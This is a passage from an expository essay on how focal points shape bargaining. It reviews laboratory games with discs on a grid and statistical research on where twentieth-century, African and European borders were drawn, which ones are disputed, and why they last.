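In the game with X and Y, each player chose from a menu of complete settlements, whereas governments usually claim particular pieces of land. In 1992 Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had tried something closer to that with playing cards. They dealt each player four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and unless one player held them all, the two could pool their cards and share the money. Each wrote down a demand, and both players got what they asked for only if their demands totalled no more than £10.

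The number of aces each player contributed did not matter under the rules, but it changed what people asked for. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. When one held three and the other held one, about half still asked for £5. A third of the players with one ace asked for only £2.50. Of those with three aces, just 12 per cent asked for £7.50, while 24 per cent asked for £6, a compromise between the two obvious answers of £5 and £7.50.

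Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, developed a game that looks more like a territorial dispute. The board is a nine-by-nine grid, with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs worth money lie on the grid, and each player claims as many as they like without seeing the other's claims. Both players keep the discs they claimed unless they both claimed even one of the same discs, in which case neither gets anything.

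A disc is worth the same wherever it lies, but its position suggests who should take it. In the 1994 study, people had to assign circles to squares on a similar grid in the same way as a partner, and they usually gave each circle to the nearer square.

Suppose a £6 disc lies near the left-hand player and a £5 disc near the right-hand player. If both take the nearer disc, Left earns £6 and Right earns £5. They also agree if both take the farther disc, which reverses the payoffs. Right would prefer the second result. If Right thinks Left will take the nearer disc with probability p, Right expects to earn £5 × p by claiming the £5 disc and £6 × (1 − p) by claiming the £6 disc. Right should therefore claim the £5 disc if p exceeds 6/11, or about 55 per cent.

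In the experiment, 76 per cent of left-hand players and 78 per cent of right-hand players claimed the nearer disc. A left-hand and a right-hand player paired at random would therefore agree about 65 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.78 + 0.24 × 0.22). The researchers compared this with boards where both discs lay midway between the bases. The table shows the average share of the available money that randomly paired players would collect.

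| Values of the two discs | Both discs midway | One disc nearer each player |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 47% | 84% |
| £6 and £5 | 49% | 65% |
| £8 and £3 | 46% | 51% |
| £10 and £1 | 35% | 37% |

A difference of £1 cut the benefit of the cue from 38 percentage points to 16, whereas a difference of ten cents had eliminated it with X and Y. On the £10 and £1 board, the remaining benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. As the gap widens, the player on the poorer side needs more confidence that the other player will follow the cue. With £8 and £3, that player should accept the £3 disc only if the probability that the other takes the £8 disc is above 73 per cent. With £10 and £1, the threshold is 91 per cent.

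Nearness may have held up better than the letter X under a small conflict because it links a particular person to a particular object, as ownership does. The researchers also described the game as a chance to agree on a division, which may have encouraged players to see it as a bargain.

Other boards had four or eight discs and so allowed many more divisions. Nearness substantially improved agreement on these boards too, and players tended to treat a cluster of neighbouring discs as a single block. The fairest division of these boards gave the players either equal shares or £6 and £5, so these games did not test whether anyone would follow the cue to a much smaller share.

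### Ninety seconds to negotiate

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, gave players 90 seconds to see each other's claims and change their own. If both accepted a deal before then, it became final. Otherwise, their claims at the deadline decided the result, and if those overlapped, both players still got nothing. The experiment used 30 boards and 312 students, in two sets of sessions.

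On the board with £6 on one side and £5 on the other, about 97 per cent of pairs agreed on how to divide the two discs. Nearness still influenced who got the larger one. In the first set of sessions, the player nearer to the £6 disc took it in 58 per cent of pairs and the other player took it in 39 per cent, an average advantage of 19 pence for the nearer player. In the second set, the figures were 69 and 27 per cent, and the advantage was 42 pence. With £8 and £3, about a quarter of pairs ended with nothing, and nearness gave neither player a reliable advantage.

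The nearness cue had little effect when it conflicted with a fairer division. One board had discs of £2 and £1 near one player and two £4 discs near the other, so the nearness rule would have given them £3 and £8. None of the 72 pairs agreed to that. Sixty-eight divided the discs into £5 and £6, the most equal division that used all the money. The player nearer the £4 discs still got the £6 share more often, and so earned about 24 pence more on average.

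Players did not waste money to follow the cue, either. On a board with a £5 disc on each side and a £1 disc in the middle, they could have taken £5 each and left the £1. Fewer than one pair in ten did so, the same proportion as when all three discs lay midway between the bases.

The timing of the agreements is evidence against one of Schelling's arguments. He reasoned that talks with a fixed deadline must end in a last silent move. If both sides know that a landmark would settle that move, neither should accept less beforehand than the landmark would give it, so the landmark should shape the talks from the start. In the experiment, many pairs agreed within 30 seconds. In most of the others, both players held out for the larger share until one backed down in the final seconds or both lost everything.

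Nearness mattered mainly in early agreements. It gave the favoured player a statistically significant advantage in 8 of 14 comparisons among pairs who agreed in the first minute, but in only 1 of 14 among the rest. Isoni and colleagues infer that nearness mainly influenced players who disliked a contest. Players who bargained until the deadline mostly ignored it, even though only they reached the silent last move that Schelling had in mind.

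Claiming more early on had a similarly short-lived effect. On boards without a spatial cue, a player who had claimed £1 more than the other after five seconds finished about 19 pence ahead on average. Among pairs who bargained for more than a minute, the advantage fell to about 8 pence, because by then both players were usually demanding the same amount.

### Later tests of conflict

In all these games, the players disagreed about which outcome was better, and one of them also ended up with less. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated conflict from inequality with what they called the pizza night game. A wife and husband must meet at one of two pizza restaurants without communicating. She enjoys pizza more than he does, so she will have the better evening wherever they meet, but neither prefers one restaurant to the other. Players in such a game agreed less often than players with equal payoffs,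 but more often than players with conflicting preferences, even when one player stood to earn 17 and the other 4.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, tested whether players coordinate better when they do not know that their interests conflict. Some players were told only their own payoffs from the discs. These players claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew about the conflict. They paid attention to their own payoffs even though those payoffs could not help them coordinate. The result gives little support to the idea that governments would settle on a landmark more easily if each kept the value of the disputed land secret.

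Governments also decide in groups. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found in 2019 that teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly. This gives mild support to Schelling's examples, many of which involve committees or military staffs.

In the experiment that Isoni and colleagues published in 2025, each disc was a separate dispute, so players who both claimed the same disc no longer lost the others. The researchers compare this to states that agree on some of their borders and leave others in dispute. A player never earns less by claiming every disc, but if both players do so, they get nothing. Between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed every disc, depending on the board. Most of the others claimed one of the shares in the most equal division, which is consistent with team reasoning.

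Players favoured the discs on their own side. Pairs collected 43 per cent of the money on boards with a spatial cue and 40 per cent on boards without one. When the cue favoured one player, that player could expect £2.47 on average and the other £2.01. These results make the effect of nearness more credible, but they are not a fully independent replication, because the researchers ran the sessions at the same time as their 2013 experiment and drew the 100 participants from the same pool at the University of East Anglia.

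### From students to states

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single cue, which no history of borders can do. Researchers can move a disc across a board, leave every rule and payoff unchanged, and see whether people divide the money differently. When people do, the disc's position must be the reason. The experiments show that a cue with no military or legal value can influence a bargain, and that some people will accept a smaller share because of it.

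These experiments provide much less evidence of how strong the effect would be between governments. Participants in the 2014 experiment earned £15.12 on average, including £5 for turning up. Even Parravano and Poulsen's highest stakes were tiny compared with the value of a province. The players also had equal power. If they clashed, both got nothing, whereas a strong state may expect to lose less from a war than its neighbour, or to win it. Students who give way to an anonymous partner also do not have to defend the decision to voters or generals.

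The two-disc boards may understate how much a landmark helps people agree, because they have only two sensible divisions and players who ignore the cue still agree about half the time. On the 100-kilometre strip, commanders without a river would almost never have named the same line, so a river would have helped far more. The respondents who avoided the river in Schelling's map puzzle hardly ever matched each other either.

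States may also differ in what they notice and what they will accept. In 2014, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing tested American and Indian players with three coloured options, one of which gave equal payoffs. Indian players were more likely than Americans to choose an unequal option when the researchers drew attention to it, while Americans responded more strongly when the researchers pointed to the equal one. Two students from the same British university probably share more assumptions about which division is obvious than two rival governments do.

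Most of these experiments end when the players have made their choices, so they provide little evidence about how long a line would last. The review by Isoni and colleagues cites bargaining experiments from 1983 and 1993 as evidence that an outcome can persist once researchers have induced people to adopt it. This gives some support for the power of precedent, but a laboratory session is much shorter than the life of a border.

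Sugden nevertheless suggested a parallel with the Cold War in an interview with the American Economic Association. He said that the United States' inaction during the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis may have reflected a tacit agreement that each superpower would give way in the other's sphere of influence, much as players leave the discs on the far side of the board to the other player. But being closer to a disc doesn't make a player stronger, whereas the Soviet Union could move troops into Hungary far more easily than the United States could, and the United States had a similar advantage around Cuba. Each superpower might have backed down solely because of the other's military advantage.

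## Statistics on how twentieth-century borders were drawn

Most new international borders in the twentieth century followed the edge of a province, a colony or an earlier state, whether a country had broken up or one state had taken land from another. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) collected data on borders created by secession, partition and the use of force, and concluded that new borders "are rarely new".

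They argue that an old line solves a short-term problem and a long-term one. In the short term, negotiators have to pick one line from all those both sides would accept, the problem Schelling described. In the long term, everyone who lives or trades near the border has to know where each government's authority ends. A border precedent is an earlier boundary that a state can point to when it draws or disputes a border.

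### Reasons to reuse an old line

Old lines are easy to propose because negotiators can name a provincial boundary in a few words, and maps, laws and land registers already record where it runs. To draw a new line through the same territory, they have to describe every bend, and they can disagree about each one.

Following old provincial borders also saves money. A province usually has its own courts, tax offices and police, and a government that takes over the whole province can keep them running. If the new border cuts through the province, both governments have to reorganise, because some villages lose their court and others their market.

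People who live near an old boundary have already coordinated on it. Merchants, officials and farmers know where one set of rules ended and another began. They have arranged their affairs around that boundary and expect their neighbours to have done the same. If the boundary moves, they all have to change their habits at once, and until they do, nobody can be sure whose rules apply.

Reusing an old line reduces the reorganisation needed, regardless of what anyone expects a rival to do. A king dividing his realm between two heirs would still benefit from keeping the provinces whole, even with nobody to bargain with. So even if nearly every new border reused an old line, that alone would not show that the old lines worked as focal points.

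### Precedents and later disputes

The precedents that Carter and Goemans studied include internal frontiers, such as the edges of provinces, and external ones, such as the borders of earlier states. Selection bias may exaggerate how strongly new borders depend on these precedents, at least for secessions. A region that already has a parliament, a budget and a police force is better placed to break away than a scattered population without them. Movements without a province of their own may have failed before anyone had to draw them a border, so a count of successful secessions would leave them out.

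Carter and Goemans also found that borders with a precedent had fewer territorial disputes afterwards, and that when a dispute did arise, the risk of a military confrontation was much lower. But these borders are not all independent evidence, because the collapse of a single federation can create several at once, with some of the same neighbours and grievances.

Borders that follow old lines may also be calmer for reasons other than precedent. Negotiators are most likely to abandon an old line where the two sides already hate it, and such places would probably have seen disputes wherever the border went. Age matters too, because a border from the 1990s has had far less time to attract a dispute than one from the 1920s, and many 1990s borders are former boundaries between the republics of a federation. In a later article, *The temporal dynamics of new international borders*, Carter and Goemans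 (2014) found that new borders on old administrative lines became stable much faster than others, which makes it less likely that age explains the whole difference.

### National groups and defensible ground

Carter and Goemans found that precedent, in the form of earlier administrative frontiers, explained where states drew new borders in the twentieth century. They tested it against two older ideas, neither of which explained the new borders: that nationalism puts borders at the edges of the areas where national groups live, and that military advantage puts them along ground that an army can defend.

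Any such test is difficult because one line can fit all three explanations. A ridge may be the edge of both a province and a language area. The informative cases are those where the three do not coincide. If negotiators follow provincial boundaries across open plains as readily as along ridges, the ridges probably do not explain their choice.

Research on Europe gives ethnic geography a larger role. Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman (2025), in *Shaping states into nations*, used data on where ethnic groups have lived since 1855 to ask whether a boundary between two groups makes a state border there more likely. They could not treat each stretch of land as a separate case, because borders have to join up. If places A and B are both in the same state as place C, no border can run between A and B.

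They therefore modelled the whole political map at once, as a network of points covering the continent, with each point linked to its neighbours. Each possible map sorts the points into states and has an "energy", E, which is the sum of the values on all the links that stay inside a state. The map's probability is proportional to e^(−E). If a link that crosses an ethnic boundary has a higher value, maps that keep both its ends in one state become less likely.

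In a toy version with three points, A, B and C, each link is worth −1 when its ends share a state. The map with one state has an energy of −3, the three maps with two states have −1 each, and the map with three states has 0. The chance that a border separates A from B is about 22 per cent. If the people at A belong to a different ethnic group from those at B and C, and this raises the value of A's two links from −1 to 0, the chance of a border between A and B increases to about 56 per cent.

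Using the real data, the researchers estimated how much an ethnic boundary changes these values. They found that it makes two places more likely to be in different states, or to end up in different states later, and that secession was an important reason. Border changes in Asia showed a similar pattern, but those in Africa and the Americas did not. *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, by Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, also finds that nationalism has brought state and national borders closer together in Europe. Two of the book's four authors also worked on the network model, so the book is not an independent check.

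These results and Carter and Goemans's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Ethnic grievances may determine which regions try to secede, while old provincial boundaries set where the new border goes. For example, most people in a province might belong to a national minority, with more of the same group living just outside it. If the province secedes along its old boundary, the political map comes closer to the ethnic map, as Müller-Crepon and his co-authors would predict. But the border still follows the administrative line exactly, and it leaves some of the minority outside the new state.

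Administrative borders can also shape ethnic ones. *Building tribes*, a study of sub-Saharan Africa, argues that governments tend to favour the largest group in each administrative unit, so members of smaller groups assimilate or move away. To test this, the study looks at straight administrative boundaries, which officials are unlikely to have drawn around existing settlements. The share of the unit's main group rises noticeably at these boundaries too. After a few generations, a border along an old provincial line may look like an ethnic border because the province helped to sort people by ethnicity. This sorting harms minorities.

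The economists Kitamura and Lagerlöf found that seas, mountains and marshes affected where hostile European states fought their battles. They also compared pairs of European cities and found that, at a given distance, two cities were less likely to belong to the same state if more of this terrain lay between them. Capitals also tended to be closer together where the terrain between them was harder to cross.

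A marsh can stop an army, but it makes a poor focal point because it has no sharp edge and may be many kilometres wide. Marshes more likely affected the map of Europe because they were hard to cross than because they were prominent. The comparison of cities also concerns which places ended up under one government, and difficult terrain could determine that long before anyone had to choose an exact line.

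Weese's *European Political Boundaries as the Outcome of a Self-Organizing Process* reaches a similar result with a model. Large countries in the model are more efficient than small ones but have to hold together places that differ more, and the balance between efficiency and these differences determines the map. A few natural barriers, none especially extreme, could change which countries emerged. Terrain can therefore shape borders even in a model without focal points.

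### Rivers and older states in Africa

Most African borders were first drawn after the Berlin conference of 1884–85. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) traces the history of all 107 borders between African territories as they stood around 1960. By 1887 only 31 per cent of these borders existed even in a first version, and 7 per cent had reached their final form. The median border first appeared in 1891 and took its final form in 1908. These dates conflict with the usual account that European governments divided the continent at the conference. That account also holds that they knew almost nothing about Africa and drew most of the borders with a ruler, which would make it the least likely place to find borders based on precedent.

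The European powers learned a good deal about the land in Africa, mostly because they needed the knowledge to compete with one another. They had agreed to accept treaties with African rulers as evidence of a claim. Under a principle they called suzerainty, a treaty with a ruler covered all the territory that the ruler governed. British agents signed about one such treaty a year between 1808 and 1883, and an average of 59 a year over the next ten years.

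A European power that had a treaty with an African ruler wanted that ruler's domain to be as large as possible, while its rivals wanted it to be small. Both sides had to find out where the domain ended. African rulers knew far more about this and used the opportunity to defend their territory. Rivals disputed fanciful claims but usually accepted well-documented ones, so European claims came to end at the edges of African states. These edges were rarely sharp enough to be borders by themselves, so Paine and colleagues call them focal "frontier zones".

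For example, the border between the Congo Free State and German East Africa began as a straight north–south line. In the mid-1890s German officials realised that parts of the kingdom of Rwanda lay to the west of it. They pressed for a border along Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi river, which they had learned were the kingdom's historical limits, and eventually got it. Respecting the old frontier required no sacrifice from Germany, because the change gave it land.

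To see whether such cases were typical, the researchers divided the continent into 10,341 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and recorded which squares contained a border. The table gives the predicted probability that a square contains a border.

| Feature of the square | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| One of Africa's ten longest rivers | 14.2% | 31.3% |
| One of its ten largest lakes | 14.4% | 50.0% |
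| Frontier of a precolonial state | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| Wholly inside a precolonial state | 16.0% | 6.6% |

The figures for precolonial states allow for terrain, population density, the position of early trading posts and several other influences. The figures for rivers and lakes are simple comparisons, although the pattern held when the researchers added other variables. These effects are large, but a map of rivers would not be enough to predict a border, since more than two-thirds of the squares with a great river contain no border. A river seems to have helped two powers choose a line once both had reached the area.

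Paine and colleagues also read treaties and diplomatic histories for every border. They judged that an earlier political frontier had directly affected 66 of the 107 borders, or 62 per cent, and that precolonial African states were involved in 47 of these. Deciding what counts as a direct effect takes judgement, as they acknowledge, and other coders might find a somewhat lower figure. Water was the main physical feature of 63 per cent of the borders and straight lines of 37 per cent, well below the 80 per cent that some economists had given for borders along lines of latitude and longitude. The straight lines are mostly in deserts, where there was little else to use as a border and little to fight over.

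The total is also weak evidence for a theory of focal points because some of these borders separated two colonies of the same empire, so a single government drew them and had no rival's expectations to guess. Paine and colleagues expected rivers and old kingdoms to matter there too, because a colony is easier to run if it contains a whole kingdom. Only the borders between empires can show that a landmark helped rivals to agree. Even there, a river border could have another explanation, since both sides wanted rivers for transport and a line along the water gave each of them access.

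Müller-Crepon and his co-authors found that ethnic boundaries did not shape border changes in Africa as they had in Europe. The treaties help to explain why, since a people with a common language or culture did not necessarily have a ruler who could sign for all of them. Britain had treaties with the major Yoruba states and kept them whole within Nigeria, but the wider Yoruba area was politically divided, and France could make credible claims to its western part. In Africa, as in Carter and Goemans's data, earlier political boundaries guided new borders more than ethnic boundaries did. They did not preserve the independence of the people inside them, because the rulers whose frontiers the Europeans respected had given up control of their foreign affairs in the same treaties.

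### The legal rule

Under the principle of *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess"), a new state keeps the boundaries it had as an administrative unit unless the governments concerned agree otherwise. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declared that the principle applies wherever a territory becomes independent, and in 1991 an arbitration commission applied it to the republics of Yugoslavia.

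This rule could produce most of the pattern in the secessions even if salience had no effect. Transfers between existing states offer a way to separate the two explanations, because the rule applies to new states and does not require these transfers to follow old lines. If they follow old lines anyway, something else must explain it. Carter and Goemans's finding covers borders that resulted from the use of force as well as from secession and partition, so the rule is unlikely to account for all of it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because transfers between existing states differ from secessions in many other ways, and some restored a state's lost territory along its former border.

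Boonen (2015), in *Borders in dispute*, accuses scholars such as Carter and Goemans of projecting today's practice onto the past. When the Spanish colonies in America became independent, *uti possidetis* could mean that a government kept whatever land it actually held, including land it had conquered. Leaders could build their states out of viceroyalties, provinces or units in between, and they often treated the resulting borders as provisional. After the First World War, strategic, military, economic, ethnographic and political considerations influenced the new borders in Europe and the Near East. *Uti possidetis* only later came to mean that the legal boundary on the day of independence is final.

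Boonen also disputes that diplomats kept old boundaries because everyone already knew them. On this account, diplomats had seen the violence that followed attempts to divide India and Palestine between communities, and they kept the old boundaries to discourage anyone from attempting similar divisions.

The objection makes it hard to believe that a single motive guided border-making for a hundred years, and a count for the whole century can hide large swings. It does less to weaken the finding that old lines were common, because a strong tendency over a century allows exceptions, even a cluster of them after one war. The fear that Boonen describes may even have made old lines more useful as focal points. Once diplomats let one community redraw a border to suit itself, they have trouble explaining why the next may not, whereas "no changes" is a limit everyone can recognise. The commission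 on Yugoslavia took this position when it concluded that self-determination "must not involve changes to existing frontiers".

### Convenience, law, power and salience

Of the competing explanations, convenience, the idea that old lines are easier to live with, has the best direct evidence. According to *International Trade and Coordination* (2017), trade recovers significantly faster after states draw a new border along an old line than after they draw one with no precedent. The paper's explanation is that a border along an old line disturbs existing business networks very little, or even restores them, while an unprecedented one cuts through them.

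*Endogenous Borders?*, a study of Central European trade between 1885 and 1933, cautions that borders may follow existing gaps in trade as well as cause them. If two provinces never traded much, a border between them will do little damage because there was little trade to disrupt. Convenience also can't explain the whole pattern, since no European government had offices along the Ruzizi when Germany asked for a border there.

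Law is a weaker explanation for the century as a whole, because the rule became firm only in the second half and never covered transfers between existing states. But it has mattered a great deal in deciding which old lines count. Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union each had several levels of administrative boundary, all of them on the map, so prominence alone could not have determined which level to use. In the early 1990s other governments recognised the republics, which were the top level, and turned down lower-level units such as Kosovo and Chechnya. When Kosovo did declare independence in 2008, it kept its former provincial boundaries, even though the rule had not given it a state.

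An essay from the foreign-policy institute CIRSD argues that the strongest state in the international system is best able to fit borders to its own interests. *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* describes the stability of borders since the 1950s as an implicit bargain among the major powers, each of which refrains from changing borders by force as long as the others do. If that is right, small states have kept their inherited boundaries partly because large ones found it safer to leave all boundaries alone. But such a bargain also needs a limit that every party can identify, so the power of strong states and the salience of existing borders may together keep borders stable.

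Carter and Goemans found that old administrative lines explained new borders better than defensible ground did, in a study that included borders resulting from force. If strength alone decided borders, winners would be expected to take whatever ground they wanted or could most easily defend. As with Schelling's rivers, a government that claims a whole province can stop at its edge without seeming greedy or weak. There is often more than one precedent, so a strong state may still choose the one that suits it best. In South America, Bolivia and Peru told their arbitrator to apply the boundaries of 1810, while Venezuela and Colombia used those of 1880. Brazil settled with three of its neighbours on the basis of who held the land.

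Carter and Goemans studied the lines that governments chose. To measure how much salience contributed, researchers would also need data on the old lines that negotiators passed over, and a separate count of boundaries disused for so long that no court, tax office or trade route still depended on them. If rivals kept returning to those disused boundaries, neither convenience nor the wishes of the stronger side would easily explain it.

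## Statistics on which borders are disputed and which last

An old line that negotiators pass over can still matter, because a government may later cite it to demand the land between it and the border they chose. Most borders, however, do not attract a territorial claim, which is a government's formal demand for land on the other side of an existing border. Simmons, in *Trade and Territorial Conflict*, cites an estimate that states have disputed fewer than a third of all international borders since the Second World War. Even in the Middle East, neighbours had accepted treaties for 80 per cent of the land boundaries, according to a 1992 count.

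### Africa, one kilometre at a time

Neighbours may dispute only the part of a border that crosses open country and accept the longer part that follows a river. A study that treats each border as a single case will count both parts as disputed. In *The Politics of Territorial Claims* (2017), the political scientists Hein Goemans and Kenneth Schultz avoided this problem by dividing more than 76,000 kilometres of African borders into one-kilometre segments and recording which ones governments had disputed since independence. They found 29 disputes on 27 of the 102 borders, covering nearly 14,000 kilometres, or 18 per cent of the total length.

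Governments disputed segments along rivers and watersheds less often than other segments. They disputed nearly all the stretches without a defined border at independence, and were more likely to dispute a border that the colonial powers had moved. These patterns fit Schelling's account. Two governments can both identify a river, but they have no obvious line to agree on where the frontier is undefined, and can each favor a different line where the border has moved. But a river also keeps farmers and herders apart, so there may be fewer encroachments to quarrel about.

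Other results fit less well. Neither a border's age nor its demarcation on the ground had a clear effect on disputes. If disputes came mainly from doubt about where a border runs, pillars and fences should have prevented some of them. Governments may have put up most of their pillars where they already expected trouble, which would hide the benefit, but the data don't directly support the idea that marking a border prevents disputes.

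The watershed result is also fragile, because it fades when the segments are longer than 50 kilometres. Neighbouring kilometres are not independent cases. A single dispute over 400 kilometres of mountains produces 400 disputed one-kilometre segments, so 29 disputes can look like 14,000 pieces of evidence. Longer segments reduce this problem but describe the landscape less precisely, since a 60-kilometre segment may follow a watershed for only half its length. The result may therefore fade because it came partly from counting the same disputes repeatedly, or because the longer segments are too coarse to show a real effect.

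Goemans and Schultz also compared how well different explanations predicted the claims governments made. A model based on the quality of the border predicted 6 per cent of them, while a model based on ethnic politics predicted 36 per cent.

A feature can lower the risk of a dispute and still be almost useless for prediction. Suppose that governments dispute 10 per cent of river segments and 20 per cent of all others, so that a river halves the risk. The best guess for any segment is still "no dispute", because even away from rivers 80 per cent of segments are undisputed. That guess would be right for most segments but would miss every disputed one. The 6 per cent figure is therefore compatible with a real effect of rivers, but it does mean that a map of rivers, watersheds and colonial changes would be of little help in predicting where the next claim will come.

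The ethnic model is based on whether a border divides a people and how much political power that people has. Somalia is a well-known example. Ethnic Somalis governed the country after independence in 1960, and their government claimed the Somali-inhabited parts of Ethiopia and Kenya as well as what is now Djibouti. Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977 and lost, and none of these borders moved.

Ethnic divisions do much to explain where African governments claimed territory, yet Müller-Crepon and his co-authors found that ethnic boundaries did not shape border changes in Africa as they had in Europe. Somalia's failure helps to reconcile these findings, because a divided people can give a government a reason to demand land even when its neighbour has no reason to hand it over.

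### Rival precedents

When a border moves, its earlier position survives on maps and in treaties. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (2016), Scott Abramson and David Carter mapped European borders from 1648 to 1789 and found that after 1815 governments were more likely to claim territory where those borders had run. The claims came later, so they cannot have caused the old borders. Abramson and Carter also tested whether natural resources or military advantage could explain the claims, and concluded that the old borders had an effect of their own.

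An abandoned border can encourage a claim by making the claim look limited. On the 100-kilometre strip, suppose the border now runs at kilometre 30 and West demands the land up to kilometre 50, where the border ran a century ago. East would lose 20 kilometres by agreeing, or all 70 if West then kept going. Resisting would be as bad for East as losing 40 kilometres. If East thinks the probability that West will stop at the old border is s, it expects to lose 20s + 70(1 − s) = 70 − 50s kilometres by agreeing. East should agree if s is above 60 per cent.

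West could demand less, for example the land up to kilometre 47, and East would then need to be only about 57 per cent sure that West would stop. But nothing marks kilometre 47, so East has little reason to be even that confident. The larger demand is easier to accept because it ends at the old border. Schelling's retreating army could stop at a river because both sides expected it to, and a government can use the same kind of expectation to take land.

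Abramson and Carter's result is compatible with Carter and Goemans's finding that borders with a precedent have fewer disputes, because the studies make different comparisons. Carter and Goemans asked whether the present border follows an old line. Abramson and Carter asked whether old lines run through an area, including lines that no longer serve as borders. If a province has had the same boundary for two centuries and that boundary becomes the border, neither neighbour has another line to propose. But if the boundary has moved three times, each neighbour can pick the version it likes best, and a border on any one of them leaves somebody with a grievance that an old map supports.

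The African evidence is consistent with this, since borders that colonial officials had moved were more likely to cause disputes. Schelling's requirement that a focal point be both unique and prominent therefore applies to a border's history as well as to the landscape.

Ecuador and Peru both accepted that new states should inherit colonial boundaries, but that principle did not settle which boundary applied. Spain set up a court district based in Quito in 1563, and in 1802 the king transferred Maynas, a large Amazonian territory, from the authorities further north to the viceroyalty of Peru. Ecuador relied on the 1563 decree and Peru on the 1802 one. They fought over part of the area as late as 1995 and settled the dispute in 1998.

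Poland and Soviet Russia had even more old lines to choose from. When Poland regained independence in 1918, its leaders could point to the eastern border of 1772, before Russia, Prussia and Austria began dividing the country. Further partitions in 1793 and 1795 had created other lines to the west. After a war, the two countries agreed in 1921 on a border close to the 1793 line. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained a border further west, part of which ran near the 1795 line. Military success did much to decide which line prevailed, but at every stage the stronger side could present its demand as the return of an earlier border.

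An internal boundary still in use can serve the same purpose. In 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian provinces, including areas its army did not hold, so its claim followed the provincial boundaries rather than the front line.

Abramson and Carter's result has two weaknesses as evidence that old borders cause claims. First, old borders are most common where powerful states have fought repeatedly, as in Poland and along the Rhine, and whatever made those regions worth fighting over in 1700 may also have made them so in 1900. Measures of resources and terrain capture only some of these possible reasons. Second, a government that already wants land may search its archives for a map that supports a claim. In that case, the old border would affect how much land the government demands, but not whether it makes a claim.

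### What grows up around a border

A precedent may help a border at first, but people's later behaviour can give governments new reasons to leave it alone. Simmons argues that political scientists have paid too much attention to the land one side gains and the other loses, and too little to what both gain from having a settled border at all.

Traders are among the main beneficiaries of a settled border. A dispute may turn violent, and even a peaceful one may lead customs officers to obstruct goods from the other side or soldiers to close the crossings. A company that is unsure about relations between the two governments has less reason to look for suppliers or customers across the border. *Rules over Real Estate* (2005), the published version of Simmons's study, adds that a settled border helps to secure property rights. The owner of a mine near the border needs to know which country's courts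 can confirm their title to it.

Simmons tested the argument on neighbouring countries in Latin America with a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. In its simplest form, trade is proportional to Y₁Y₂/Dᵇ, where Y₁ and Y₂ are the sizes of the economies, D is the distance and b is estimated from the data. Simmons found that countries with a border dispute traded significantly less than the model predicted, even after allowing for the threat or use of force, so a claim can reduce trade even without fighting.

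Countries that trade little also have less to lose from a dispute, so weak trade may encourage claims as well as result from them. But governments have often treated settlement and trade as linked. Argentina and Bolivia dealt with border issues in their 1868 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. In 1984, Argentina and Chile settled their dispute over the Beagle Channel and signed a treaty of friendship and commerce. Saudi Arabia and Yemen settled their border in 2000, after the prospect of finding oil and gas in the area gave them a reason to negotiate.

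These benefits don't depend on where the line runs, as long as both governments accept it. The evidence on trade therefore helps explain why an accepted border lasts, but not why governments put it where they did.

Other habits make a border harder to move over time. Simmons and Goemans (2021) describe in *Built on Borders?* how maps and mass schooling taught people where their country ended and who belonged inside it. As more people organise their lives around the same line, it becomes more useful to everyone else, and a government loses more by ignoring it. Local leaders who quarrelled over land often asked the central government to decide, which strengthened its authority up to the border.

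Moving a border can become less worthwhile as the border ages. Suppose a government would gain land worth 20 by moving it, and that every year people make new arrangements worth 2 that a move would destroy. A move in the fifth year would destroy 10, and after the tenth year a move would destroy more than it gained. A government that doesn't care about the people who bear these losses may move the border anyway, and one that expects to move it eventually has a reason to do so early.

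Carter and Goemans's *International Trade and Coordination* gives some idea of how slowly people rebuild such arrangements. Where a new border had no precedent, trade recovered more slowly and suffered long-term damage. If businesses could easily find new suppliers and customers, that damage should have disappeared within a few years.

*On the economic consequences of the peace* (Wolf, Schulze and Heinemeyer, 2011) found that the new borders in Central Europe after the First World War had only a limited effect on trade, because they followed economic divisions that had appeared in the late nineteenth century. This suggests that a border may last if people on either side already did little business with each other, since fewer of them would have a reason to want it moved.

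Goemans and Schultz found no clear effect of a border's age on claims in Africa, although older borders should attract fewer claims if habits steadily protect them. Paine and colleagues' histories show that most African borders date from the same few decades, so the sample may contain too little variation in age to reveal an effect. Many of these borders also ran through places where the government had few schools, courts or customs posts, and a border that hardly affects daily life may not become much more secure with age.

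### Poland after the empires left

Governments, soldiers and international law hold a current border in place, so the effect of habit is hard to isolate. The lines that once partitioned Poland are a better test. For more than a century, Russia, Prussia (later Germany) and Austria each ruled part of the country under different laws and connected it to their own railways. After 1918, the new Polish state wanted to erase the partition lines, and no foreign government defended them. If the lines still affected trade, the reason had to be what people and governments had built around them.

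Wolf (2005) found in *Path dependent border effects* that the old imperial borders within Poland were still diverting a large amount of trade 15 to 20 years after reunification. At reunification, the railways still led to Berlin, Vienna or St Petersburg instead of forming a Polish network, and merchants had suppliers and customers in the old imperial markets.

But Trenkler and Wolf (2005), in *Economic integration across borders*, found that by the mid-1920s the lines no longer reduced economic integration. By their measure, interwar Poland was about as integrated as nineteenth-century France. The two results may concern different aspects of the economy. Prices in Warsaw and Poznań could begin to move together while most merchants in each city still bought from familiar suppliers nearby.

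Together these studies suggest that habits can outlive a border by several years, and perhaps by two decades, but not that habits alone can preserve one. Although the partition lines had shaped Polish life for generations, they lost their legal force as soon as a single government controlled both sides, and their economic effects gradually faded. A border between two states lasts longer partly because each government has a reason to defend it.

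### Fewer conquests, or smaller ones

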